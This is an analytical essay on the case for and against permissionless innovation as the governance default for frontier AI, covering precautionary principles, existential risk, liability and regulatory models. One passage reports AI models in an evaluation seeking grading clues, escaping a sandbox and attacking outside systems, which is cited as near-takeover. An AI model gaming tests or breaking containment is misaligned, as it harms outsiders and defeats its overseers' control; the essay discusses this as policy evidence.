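# Critiques of permissionless innovation as the default rule for advanced AI

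## What permissionless innovation means and why its defenders apply it to AI

Permissionless innovation is the principle that people may develop and sell new technologies without first asking a public authority, unless someone makes a compelling case that the technology will cause serious harm. Its best-known advocate is Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst who set it out in a book while working at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University. Thierer and others have since argued that governments should also make this the default for artificial intelligence.

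That proposal has met the most resistance when applied to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. AI-safety advocates object that some of the harms these models might cause would be irreversible. Consumer advocates and legal scholars doubt that courts can repair damage afterwards, or that the history of the internet is much of a guide. People have also long argued over which firms gain from regulation and which gain from its absence.

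### A rule about the burden of proof

In the second edition of *Permissionless Innovation*, first published in 2014, Thierer (2016) wrote that experimentation with new technologies and business models "should generally be permitted by default", and that society can deal with any problems later. The default does not apply when someone makes a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm. In *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, Thierer, Castillo O’Sullivan and Russell (2017) applied the same definition to AI.

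A governance default is the rule that applies when evidence of harm is missing or disputed. Suppose a company wants to release a medical chatbot and nobody knows whether it is dangerous. Permissionless innovation lets the company release it and requires anyone who wants to stop the release to produce evidence of harm. The opposite default requires the company to show that the chatbot is safe before releasing it. The same facts can therefore lead to different outcomes, and when people know little about a technology, the choice of default decides many cases.

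Defenders of permissionless innovation are not calling for lawlessness. Thierer says that the position is not "absolutist" and that precaution is sometimes necessary, though he wants a rigorous benefit-cost analysis each time. *Law Proofing the Future*, by the law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026), is the fullest recent defence of the idea and calls it a "jurisprudential allocation of burdens".

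It is less clear how heavy the burden is. Thierer's definition requires a compelling case that an invention *will* bring serious harm, and a well-argued forecast could in principle meet that standard. But a few pages later Thierer asks for "clear evidence of actual, not merely hypothesized, harm", which no forecast can supply. The difference matters a good deal for AI because its most feared harms have not happened.

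### The weak and strong precautionary principles

Thierer argues throughout against the precautionary principle, a name that covers several principles for acting against possible harm before anyone has proved it. Two texts from environmental policy show how widely these principles differ.

The weak form of the precautionary principle appears in Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures. Principle 15 does not require anyone to prove that an activity is safe.

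The strong form of the precautionary principle came out of a January 1998 meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin. One of the conveners, the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), published the result in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). Under this form, any threat of harm to health or the environment is enough to call for precaution, and the proponent of the activity "should bear the burden of proof". The participants thought that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left injured people with the hard job of proving what had injured them.

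Thierer argues against the strong form. In his book he describes a rule that holds back inventions until their developers prove they will cause no harm at all, even to "cultural norms" and traditions. That goes well beyond the Wingspread participants' concern with health and the environment. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), an essay for the technology-policy blog Technology Liberation Front, he quotes the Wingspread sentence about uncertain cause and effect but leaves out the one about the burden of proof. He concludes that almost every version of the principle treats innovation as "guilty until proven innocent".

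That description is fair to Wingspread but fits Rio poorly. Under Rio's Principle 15, a government could let a product onto the market and still order inexpensive safeguards against a serious threat that scientists had not confirmed. Arguments against forbidding experiments are much weaker against a policy like that.

### Learning by trial and error

The defenders' case starts from the claim that engineers learn how a product fails largely by watching it fail. In the Technology Liberation Front essay, Thierer takes this claim from Henry Petroski, a historian of engineering who held that the shortcomings of things drive their evolution. Thierer thinks it is especially true of algorithms, which their designers revise constantly. If he is right, a rule that forbids use until the developer has proved a product safe keeps the developer from learning what is needed to prove it.

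Delaying new products can also prolong the dangers they would reduce. Thierer and colleagues cite a Mercatus projection for driverless cars: if regulation slowed their deployment by 5 percent, an additional 15,500 people would die on American roads over 31 years, and if it slowed deployment by 25 percent, 112,400 more would die over 40 years. The projection assumes that the cars are much safer than human drivers, which is what a regulator would want to see demonstrated. But if they are that much safer, people would die because of the delay, and nobody would record their deaths as caused by regulation.

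The loss when a product never appears is hard to see because the people who would have benefited do not know who they are, whereas people harmed by a faulty product can complain. Dickinson applies this point to politics, arguing that the benefits of innovation are scattered and slow to appear, while the risks are visible at once and people tend to exaggerate them. Lawmakers who respond to what they can see will therefore restrict too much.

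Advance rules can also miss harms. A regulator who writes requirements before release has to guess which dangers matter, and some guesses will be wrong. The rules will then burden harmless activity and overlook dangers that become apparent only in use.

Thierer and colleagues add reasons specific to AI. The boundaries of the field keep shifting, so a rule meant for one application may stall another. They also cite the legal scholar Matthew Scherer, who observed that AI development needs little physical infrastructure, that its contributors may be scattered across the world, and that outsiders may be unable to detect harmful features in a finished system. All this makes advance regulation difficult. But the last point also counts against permissionless innovation, because it is hard to learn by trial and error from harmful features that outsiders cannot detect.

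Their picture of the technology is now out of date. In 2017 they expected most AI of the next few decades to "remain weak and highly specialized", like a trading program that cannot plan a route through traffic. By 2026 Dickinson was writing about language models that converse, draft text that readers cannot tell from a person's, and pass the bar exam. One such model can underlie many products, and a flaw in it can affect all of them. The argument for experiment does not depend entirely on the 2017 forecast, but part of it relied on AI being a collection of separate tools that fail independently.

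### Wildavsky on anticipation and resilience

Much of this reasoning comes from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that taking risks makes life safer and that avoiding change is itself dangerous. He contrasted anticipation with resilience. Anticipation, in words quoted in the essay *Carrying the Fire*, is "a mode of control by a central mind" that tries to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers once they appear and to learn from them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World* sympathetically summarizes the case for resilience, which is that many and perhaps most serious risks are surprises. A society that has used its resources on predicted dangers has less left for unexpected ones. Greater wealth is part of resilience on this view, so slower growth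 reduces safety.

Thierer extends the idea from recovery after accidents to social adjustment in general. He describes how people worried about the telegraph, the telephone, the portable camera, caller ID and Gmail, then got used to each one or developed etiquette for it. Gmail alarmed privacy advocates in 2004 because it matched advertisements to the contents of messages, but by the summer of 2012 it had 425 million active users. These examples are good evidence that early alarm poorly predicts later opinion, but weaker evidence about safety, because nearly all of them concern privacy, etiquette or annoyance, and in none did a society have to recover from a disaster.

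Wildavsky held only that resilience is *usually* better, and accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. A decade earlier, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that if people saw their surroundings as so precarious that the slightest error could spread through the whole system and end in catastrophe, "we would need to anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover".

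### Courts, recalls and soft law

The defenders would rely mainly on ex post remedies, which follow harm, rather than ex ante rules, which a firm must satisfy before it builds or releases a product. The Technology Liberation Front essay lists tort suits (civil claims for injury), class actions, contract law, agencies' power to recall products, and consumer protection. For connected household devices, Thierer also names privacy suits, existing safety rules, and the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices.

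To these he adds "soft law", meaning standards, codes and guidance that shape conduct without being legally binding. His example for AI is the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government body. He liked the 2022 draft because its drafters intended it to respond to new risks as they emerged and did not try to list every risk beforehand. Firms can ignore soft law, but their reputation, customers' demands and the wish to avoid lawsuits give them reasons to follow it.

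Dickinson has worked out the legal side in most detail. He argues that general law, the old rules on negligence, fraud, defamation and defective goods, already covers most of what AI can do wrong. For example, ChatGPT falsely stated that an Australian mayor, Brian Hood, had gone to prison for bribery. Dickinson, following the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, says existing law covers this kind of case, since defamation has never required a human author. A company is liable if a defective design led to the false statement, or if the company learned of the statement and kept publishing it when it could have corrected the error.

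He prefers courts to legislatures because judges rule on disputes whose facts are known, while legislators have to guess and large firms tend to shape the rules they write. As a cautionary example, he cites an early lift regulation in Minnesota that required licensed attendants, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

Dickinson concedes that some AI accidents will strain the old rules. A self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that is not there and hits another vehicle. The cause might be a coding choice, poor training data or an interaction between subsystems that no one could have predicted, and the injured person may be unable to prove that anybody was careless. He offers several ways out:

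- Courts could change nothing and leave the loss to the victim's own insurance.
- They could impose strict liability, which makes the manufacturer pay without proof of fault.
- They could presume carelessness when an accident is of a kind that ordinarily happens only through negligence, and leave the defendant to rebut the presumption.
- They could adopt a proposal by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis and treat an AI system as reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average for humans and machines doing the same task.

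Dickinson declines to choose among them, though the choice determines how much protection the ex post system gives. A developer may pay nothing for an accident that nobody can explain under the first option, but always pays under the second. Thierer and colleagues warned that overly strict liability can also discourage innovation, so the defenders agree that remedies should come after the harm but not on how severe they should be.

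### The exception test

Thierer has always accepted that precaution should come first in some cases. In the Technology Liberation Front essay, he reserves the most extreme controls for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". He says autonomous weapons, or "killer robots", meet this test, and some algorithmic profiling by police may already meet it. He believes nuclear and chemical technologies also need limits, even outside military use. But he thinks the vast majority of AI applications are nothing like these technologies, and that most of their failures will be mundane.

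In 2017, Thierer and colleagues thought that more public oversight of predictive policing and sentencing programs was perhaps appropriate. They based this on the programs' connection with the state, not on the nature of the software.

Read literally, the "or" in the 2022 list means that any one of its features is enough to justify precaution. Thierer's book had described "tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic harm", as though a danger had to have all these features together. The book also listed harms that generally do not justify precaution, including improbable harms and those with a distant or unclear timeline. A danger that is catastrophic and irreversible but has no clear date fits both lists. The literal reading of the 2022 list does not help much, since many trivial harms are tangible and immediate. Thierer presumably intends the features to be weighed against one another,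 but he does not say how, and whether advanced AI warrants precaution depends on that weighing.

He is clearer about who bears the burden of proof. Critics bear it even when they argue for an exception to the rule. They must show by risk analysis that a danger is serious enough to justify a restriction, after accounting for the benefits the restriction would forgo.

Dickinson states a stronger version of the default, in which innovation proceeds "unless and until it demonstrably causes harm". He accepts new law if it is rare, modest and general, but he lists no dangers that justify acting before harm occurs. He has chatbots, cars and online shops in mind, not weapons, but his rule as written would make officials wait until an autonomous weapon had demonstrably caused harm. Thierer in 2022 wanted precaution for such weapons from the start.

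## The objection from irreversible and catastrophic harm

Trial and error works only if people survive their errors. AI-safety advocates who reject permissionless innovation often start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that some errors would leave nobody to learn from them. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

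People learned to cope with epidemics, car crashes and even world wars because such disasters happened many times and left survivors who changed their habits. Human extinction can happen only once, so no society can have learned from it or can estimate its probability from past cases. Bostrom counts the first atomic bomb test as an existential risk because some people feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but the people deciding whether to go ahead had only their best estimate at the time. He concluded that "our approach to existential risks cannot be one of trial-and-error". His list of possible causes already included a badly programmed superintelligence, which might turn the solar system into a giant calculator to solve a mathematical problem.

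Bostrom extended the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. A white ball is a technology that greatly improves human welfare, and a black ball is one that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The hypothesis is that at some level of technology, devastation becomes almost certain unless the world has much stronger preventive policing and global governance. He set the threshold for devastation at the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. People would survive a disaster of that size and could learn from it, so the 2019 argument is partly about how much harm people would suffer in order to learn, and not only about disasters that leave no one to learn from them.

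In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a study for the free-market R Street Institute, Thierer (2023) answers that even if trial and error is the wrong default, the precautionary principle does not automatically become the right one. He cites Bostrom's admission that stopping technological development would require ending inventive activity nearly everywhere, and adds that this would itself be an existential catastrophe. He says more innovation is often the best cure for the dangers of technology.

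This is a good reply to anyone who wants to halt technology in general, but Bostrom would slow the most dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them. Thierer acknowledges that Bostrom's approach is "more measured". The disagreement is therefore over whether advanced AI is one of the dangerous technologies, and who has to show that it is.

### Advanced AI and the exception test

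Whether a harm qualifies for Thierer's exception depends on how many of the test's conditions it must meet. A table in Thierer's book lists five: the harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. Suppose the danger is that people lose control of a very capable AI system at some unknown date and many of them die. The deaths would be irreversible, catastrophic and tangible, which for Thierer means physical and not psychological. But nobody can show that the event is highly probable, and an event without a date is not immediate. This harm therefore qualifies if meeting any one condition is enough, but not if all five are required.

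Thierer's texts support both the reading that a harm must meet every criterion and the reading that one is enough. The table lists the criteria without "and" or "or". Three pages later, the book refers to "immediate, irreversible, or catastrophic outcomes". But in a checklist for policymakers, Thierer and Michael Wilt reserve targeted regulation for "clear, catastrophic, immediate, and irreversible harm".

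His treatment of killer robots suggests a third reading. In the 2023 study, Thierer says everyone would agree that the risks of such weapons are "tangible, irreversible and catastrophic", and that some precautionary regulation may be necessary. He does not ask whether the harm is probable or immediate. Losing control of an advanced AI system would meet the same three conditions. Thierer treats the two cases differently because authorities can track drones and robots, which are physical objects, while general AI depends on computer code that is much harder to control. That is a reason to doubt that a rule for general AI would work, but it does not reduce the harm from losing control.

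High probability is the hardest condition to establish. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, by the law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), notes that most experts who warn of extinction do not claim it is likely, only that the risk is unclear and nobody can rule it out. The paper argues that this is enough to oblige governments to act under international law. *Rules for Robots*, by the economist James Broughel for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, sets a higher threshold. It would accept the most stringent oversight where a harm is fairly likely as well as devastating and irreversible. Its example is software that would probably give people easy ways to make dangerous pathogens.

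Broughel presumes that signs of trouble will appear before any AI catastrophe. Officials can wait for evidence to accumulate if AI systems fail in small ways before they fail in large ones, but if a dangerous system behaves well until it is capable enough to do great damage, proof that harm is highly probable will come too late to be useful.

### Whether warnings would come in time

Both sides can cite events from the summer of 2026. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes how OpenAI tested unreleased models on a set of cybersecurity problems. The models looked for the answers online, and for clues about how the researchers were grading them. They were in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that should have kept them off the open internet, but the researchers did not monitor them and gave them enough time and computing power to keep trying.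 The models eventually broke out and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Other companies' experiments also went wrong, and the targets included government websites in Australia and the United States.

An internet service usually harms people after they start using it, so complaints and lawsuits naturally begin after release. In the Hugging Face case, the harm came before any customer had the product. Permissionless innovation gives developers wide freedom to experiment, and here the experiment itself harmed outsiders.

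Broughel could fairly reply that this was the kind of early sign he expected. But MacCarthy and Beier report that Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, the non-profit that investigated the attack, felt the incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She was not sure that such a clear warning would come again before it was too late. MacCarthy and Beier call the public argument about extinction a distraction. They want officials to oversee the writing of science-based protocols for AI research, and the case for those is strong even if Cotra is wrong.

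Mistakes in frontier AI can also be harder to correct than mistakes in internet services. The owner of a website can repair it or shut it down. But some AI developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learned in training, and anyone can then copy the model and run it privately. If someone finds a dangerous ability a month after release, the developer cannot take those copies back, even if ordered to recall the model. This is a reason to test models before publishing them. Broughel worries, however, that a licensing system would cripple open-source development, which could spread control of AI beyond a few large companies.

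The speed of improvement makes waiting for evidence even riskier. METR measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would take. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows roughly tenfold in a year, so an official who spent a year studying one model would learn about a system far behind the newest ones. The figure comes largely from software tasks and does not measure danger.

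Outsiders may also be unable to get the evidence they need. In a separate report that month, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because it said the evidence could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but permissionless innovation puts the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, and here they could not see much of the evidence they would need.

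Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer a partial answer in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that AI's effects will come more slowly because people and organizations are slow to change. If they are right, society has more time than METR's figures imply. Their argument applies best to harms that depend on businesses and the public adopting AI, which the attack on Hugging Face did not.

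### Comparing the costs of two mistakes

If proof may not arrive in time, officials need some way of deciding without it. The economist Kim Kaivanto proposed one in 2025, using signal detection theory, a method for setting the threshold at which to act on unreliable evidence. An official can make two mistakes: blocking a technology that is safe, or allowing one that is harmful. Kaivanto's model compares their expected costs:

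*Expected cost ratio = (probability that the technology is safe × cost of wrongly blocking it) ÷ (probability that it is harmful × cost of wrongly allowing it)*

Each cost is the extra loss compared with making the right decision in the same circumstances. If scientists can partly tell safe technologies from harmful ones, a higher ratio means that officials should require stronger evidence of harm before blocking a technology. At intermediate ratios, they should wait and monitor. If scientists cannot tell safe from harmful at all, there is no useful evidence to wait for, so officials should decide by the ratio alone, blocking if it is below 1 and allowing if it is above 1.

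For example, suppose that scientists cannot distinguish safe technologies from unsafe ones, that wrongly blocking a technology causes a loss of 5, and that wrongly allowing one causes a loss of 1,000.

| Chance of harm | Expected cost of wrongly blocking | Expected cost of wrongly allowing | Ratio | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 × 5 = 4.95 | 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 | about 0.5 | Blocking |
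| 0.1% | 0.999 × 5 = 4.995 | 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 | about 5 | Allowing |

The answer changes when the probability of an AI catastrophe reaches about 0.5 percent. Nobody can estimate that probability precisely enough to tell whether it is above or below such a threshold. Ignorance by itself therefore supports neither default, and a rule that always allows or always blocks in the absence of proof depends on an assumption about the losses at stake.

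In the model, irreversibility adds to the loss from wrongly allowing a harmful technology. If allowing it destroys the chance to decide later with better knowledge, the loss includes the value of that chance. This lowers the ratio and strengthens the case for acting early.

The model also helps answer an objection that Broughel calls "Pascal's mugging", after the argument that any cost is justified to reduce even the most remote chance of human extinction. If extinction counted as an infinite loss, any probability above zero would justify every restriction. Kaivanto avoids this by requiring all costs to be finite. In the example, the technology goes ahead at a 0.1 percent chance of harm, even though the possible loss is 200 times the cost of blocking the technology.

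Thierer makes a related complaint about "threat inflation", or raising more concern about a threat than a disinterested analysis would justify. He fears that people who hear every new technology described as an existential risk will stop listening to warnings about the real ones. That concern is sensible, but it does not show that warnings about frontier AI are inflated. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. There are no comparable events on which to base an estimate, so his figure is a personal judgement, as a much lower one would be.

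To avoid Pascal's mugging, Broughel demands empirical evidence that the problem exists and proof that the proposed solution would work. The demand for proof is reasonable for any costly law, but the demand for evidence runs into the timing problem again.

He also tries to show that resilience should be the default. His table lists eight scenarios, which vary by whether human-level general AI is possible, how dangerous it is, and whether a policy could achieve its aim at an acceptable cost. He judges resilience the better choice in four of them and says either prevention or resilience could be better in the other four. But this count gives a scenario in which AI is harmless the same weight as one in which it could end civilization. The default also follows from how he filled in the table, which lists only "prevention or resilience" even where the risk is existential and a policy could work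 at an acceptable cost.

Kaivanto acknowledges that his model has limits. It works best with regulatory sandboxes, meaning supervised trials of a new product that are restricted in time and scale. The restrictions cap the damage from wrongly allowing a product, so officials can learn from the trial before deciding. Britain's medicines regulator, for example, runs a sandbox for AI medical devices used in the National Health Service. Kaivanto thinks this approach suits a specific application of a general-purpose model but not the model itself. A general-purpose model has open-ended uses, and its users will include careless people and criminals, so nobody can list all the possible harms and estimate how severe they would be. People can also run such models on their own machines and carry them across borders. Officials therefore cannot simply look up the equivalents of the 5 and the 1,000 for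 frontier AI.

### Bans, enforcement and rivals

Kaivanto's comparison uses the costs of a particular measure, so a ban may fail it while a testing requirement passes. This matters when judging the defenders' attacks on the most severe proposals, such as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. The bill would pause AI development indefinitely, create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, and allow prison sentences of up to 20 years for some violations.

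In the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), Thierer and Nicholas Thielman argue that the bill would give the government unprecedented power over technology and speech. To show the economic stakes, they cite a projection that companies will invest $10.3 trillion in AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032. They also argue that the bill contradicts Sanders's earlier plans to fund public programs from AI profits, since a pause would shrink those profits.

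The fear of enforcement powers deserves weight. Bostrom's remedy for a vulnerable world includes greatly expanded policing, and Broughel observes that a global totalitarian regime would itself be an existential threat. Bostrom's definition of an existential threat supports Broughel, because it covers drastic curtailment of humanity's potential, which a permanent tyranny could cause without killing anyone. Kaivanto's model can include these dangers. If enforcing the block in the invented example did damage of 10 whether or not the technology was harmful, the ratio at a 1 percent chance of harm would rise from about 0.5 to 1.5. Allowing the technology would then be the better choice under the model.

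Different rules need different amounts of enforcement. Thierer argues in the 2023 study that AI is harder to control than uranium because computing power is easy to obtain and has countless innocent uses. That is true of small models on ordinary computers but less true of frontier models, since the trillions that he and Thielman cite are being spent on very large, visible buildings. Officials could inspect how a few companies contain their experiments, as MacCarthy and Beier's proposal might require, without watching the whole population.

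Thierer's other main argument against pauses is that rivals will not stop. In a summary of a draft book chapter, *Existential Risks & Global Governance Issues around AI & Robotics*, he wrote that no major power would agree in advance not to develop offensive military AI. Broughel adds that a pause would restrain well-meaning developers and give an advantage to rogue states and terrorists. MacCarthy and Beier find the same problem among American companies, each of which fears that it would lose permanently if it slowed down alone. A law that binds all of these companies could remove that fear, but countries would need an agreement with each other.

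The American and Chinese governments moved slightly towards one in the autumn of 2026. After a summit in September, they had a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) that no written statement from the talks included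 this agreement.

Neither government announced a pause or a limit on capabilities, so Thierer's prediction about bans has held so far. The talks also fit his advice, since he calls constant communication between countries the most important strategy for these risks in the 2023 study. But they weaken the broader claim that rivalry makes restraint pointless, because rivals that report accidents to each other can learn from errors they would not otherwise have heard about.

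Kapoor and his co-authors want society to prepare more for AI's failures. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and urge governments to reform their institutions. Like Wildavsky, they favour resilience, but they ask for deliberate public work, whereas he stressed the protection that comes with wealth. Such preparation could reduce the damage from a cyberattack or an epidemic, including disasters as large as those in Bostrom's 2019 paper. It would help much less against the extinction Bostrom described in 2002, because no one would be left to recover.

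## The objection from consumer protection and law

Consumer advocates and legal scholars mostly worry about harms that society will survive, such as a hiring program that rejects applicants because of their race or a chatbot that gives a teenager dangerous advice. Trial and error can still work for harms like these, but the errors cause losses, and these critics doubt that the law will make the right people bear them. Defenders of permissionless innovation answer that the United States took the same risk with the internet and benefited.

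### The internet as precedent

In testimony to a U.S. House subcommittee, Thierer (2024) said Americans had allowed digital technologies to be "born free" and then dealt with concerns through "flexible regulatory responses". He cited the Clinton administration's 1997 *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which said that the private sector should lead and that governments should avoid undue restrictions. In 1996, Congress had passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post and over their own decisions to remove it.

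By 2020, American companies had 73 percent of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, and European companies had less than 4 percent, according to figures the law professor Anu Bradford (2024) cites in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*. In later testimony, Thierer blamed Europe's rules for its small share, citing a *Wall Street Journal* article titled "Europe Regulates Its Way to Last Place".

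Critics point to what people lost during the same years. Companies collected personal data for decades while Congress failed to pass a comprehensive privacy law. The law professor Margot Kaminski adds in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) that the Supreme Court has made it harder to sue over privacy. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Court held that people could not sue a credit reporting agency merely because it had kept inaccurate records about them. Critics also blame social media for harming children, although researchers still disagree about how much of the rise in teenage distress it caused.

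*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) uses the Collingridge dilemma to explain why rules tend to come too late. Nobody can foresee a technology's harms early on, and by the time the harms are plain, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Neither side can show much about cause from this history. Bradford attributes Europe's weakness to other causes: a market divided by national differences, more reliance on cautious banks than on venture capital, harsher bankruptcy laws, and more difficulty hiring talented foreigners. The timing also supports her, since Europe's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect only in 2018, when Amazon, Google and Facebook were already giants. But according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations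 Hinder Innovation?* (2025), she concedes that digital rules sometimes impede innovation and that her list of causes is incomplete. She gives good reason to doubt that light regulation produced the American lead, but with only two economies to compare, which differ in so many ways, nobody can say how much it contributed.

The critics' own precedents can have the same weakness. Eguiluz and colleagues note that in 1959 an airline passenger in the United States or Canada had a 1 in 25,000 chance of a fatal crash on each departure. They put the odds in the United States and the European Union today at about 1 in 29 million, and give much of the credit to stricter safety rules. But engines and navigation also improved. Thalidomide allows a better comparison. The drug caused severe abnormalities in more than 10,000 babies, but few of them were American, because Frances Kelsey, an official at the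 Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had refused to approve it without better evidence that it was safe.

The internet is also an odd precedent for a doctrine that relies on lawsuits, because Section 230 blocked many of them. American platforms faced few rules in advance and weak legal remedies afterward, so their success does not show how an industry fares when courts can hold it liable. In 2023 Thierer and Shoshana Weissmann published an R Street post titled *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated*. That position is hard to reconcile with the promise that courts will deal with AI's harms.

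### The charge of a false choice

Some critics think that defenders of permissionless innovation wrongly treat it as incompatible with precaution. According to Emotional AI's summary, *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, Rosner and Bakir (2021) object in *Governing Philosophies in Technology Policy* that some policymakers in the United States and Britain present precaution as a kind of Luddism, even though governments can combine it with freedom to experiment. Their example is the European Union's draft AI law, which banned a few uses outright, such as social scoring and systems that exploit vulnerable people, but relied on voluntary codes of conduct for low-risk systems.

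Bradford argues that a country can have both strict digital rules and a strong technology industry if it gets other things right, such as capital markets and immigration. One of her examples is an innovation prompted by the GDPR, an Apple feature that lets people stop apps from tracking them. The feature also gave Apple an advantage in advertising, because Apple could still see data that its users withheld from other companies' apps.

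Thierer has answered part of this. In the Technology Liberation Front essay, he accepts that many hybrid approaches lie between the two poles, but says it matters which pole the default is closer to. In *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything?* (2017), he grants that the precautionary principle is "not always as rigid as its critics sometimes suggest". In *Are Permissionless Innovation and Responsible Innovation Compatible?* (2017), he suggests that his view could fit with "responsible innovation", a movement that wants developers to build ethical values into products before release. *The innovation governance dilemma* (2020), a review of four approaches to governing new technology, also finds that permissionless and responsible innovation have more similarities than differences.

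Thierer's exceptions and his support for soft law therefore show that he does not oppose all rules, but they can leave serious harms without binding rules if those harms are not catastrophic. For example, a legislature might want to require companies to test hiring software for racial bias before they sell it. Biased rejections are not catastrophic, so they would fail a strict reading of the exception test, and under soft law a company could skip the testing. Thierer might still accept the requirement if its benefits clearly exceeded its costs. Bradford's evidence is relevant because more such rules would meet that standard if they reduced innovation less than he fears.

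### The limits of suing afterwards

Defenders of permissionless innovation say that victims of ordinary harms can sue, but in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt explains why many could not. In his example, an AI coding tool sometimes leaves security holes in the code it writes. A programmer uses the tool to build an app, and criminals later exploit a hole to rob the app's customers. The customers have never used the tool and may not know it exists. If they do trace the fault to it, the tool's developer can blame the programmer for failing to check the code. And if each customer has lost only a little, none of them has much reason to sue.

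Economists call this kind of harm an externality because it falls on people outside the transaction, as pollution does. Kolt argues that AI developers bear only a fraction of the harm they cause and therefore spend too little on safety. Customers cannot easily correct this by paying more for safer tools, because the programmers who buy them often cannot judge how secure the code is.

Some victims never learn that they were harmed. Kaminski describes an algorithm that helped decide which American patients should get extra medical care. It measured how ill patients were by the cost of their past treatment. Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so the algorithm rated them as healthier than they were. Researchers discovered this by analysing the data, but a patient who missed out would have had no reason to suspect the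 algorithm. Class actions, which Thierer includes among the remedies, help when many people know that they have each lost a little, but they would not have helped these patients until someone else found the fault.

Very large harms create a different difficulty, because a company cannot pay more than it has. What it should expect to pay is:

*Expected payment = probability of the harm × the smaller of the damage and what the company can pay*

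Suppose a company could pay at most $50 billion, including insurance, and its system has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's expected payment is only $0.5 billion. If it thinks only about liability, it will spend no more than that on removing the danger, even if the possible damage doubles. An essay in the magazine Noema makes this argument about an AI system that kills a million people. As a remedy, the essay proposes punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss. Courts would have to award them in smaller cases first, because a company bankrupted by a disaster could not pay them either.

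Defenders again argue that courts adapt while legislators have to guess. In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) apply this argument to AI companions, where they think hasty rules cut learning short. Kaminski partly agrees. She accepts that advance standards are hard to write because nobody can predict all the ways AI systems will fail. She also warns that rules can become static without lawsuits to show regulators what is going wrong.

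Legislatures can also make suing easier. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive under which courts would presume, in some cases, that a company's breach of its AI duties had caused the victim's injury. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. This would have helped with harms that are hard to trace, while leaving developers free to release products first. But Helberger, Morosoli and colleagues (2025) report in *Governments Want to Ease AI Regulation for Innovation, But Do Citizens Agree?* that the Commission has since announced it will drop the proposal. Courts can learn only from the cases that reach them, so defenders of permissionless innovation who rely on courts to learn have a reason to want such reforms.

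### Unlawfulness by default

The legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale would reverse the burden of proof. They called their proposal "unlawfulness by default" in *From Transparency to Justification* (2022) and developed it in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2023). A high-risk AI system would be illegal to sell until its developer had shown a public authority that it was secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate for its purpose and correctable. They follow the draft EU law's definition of "high-risk", which includes medical devices, hiring, education, policing and critical infrastructure.

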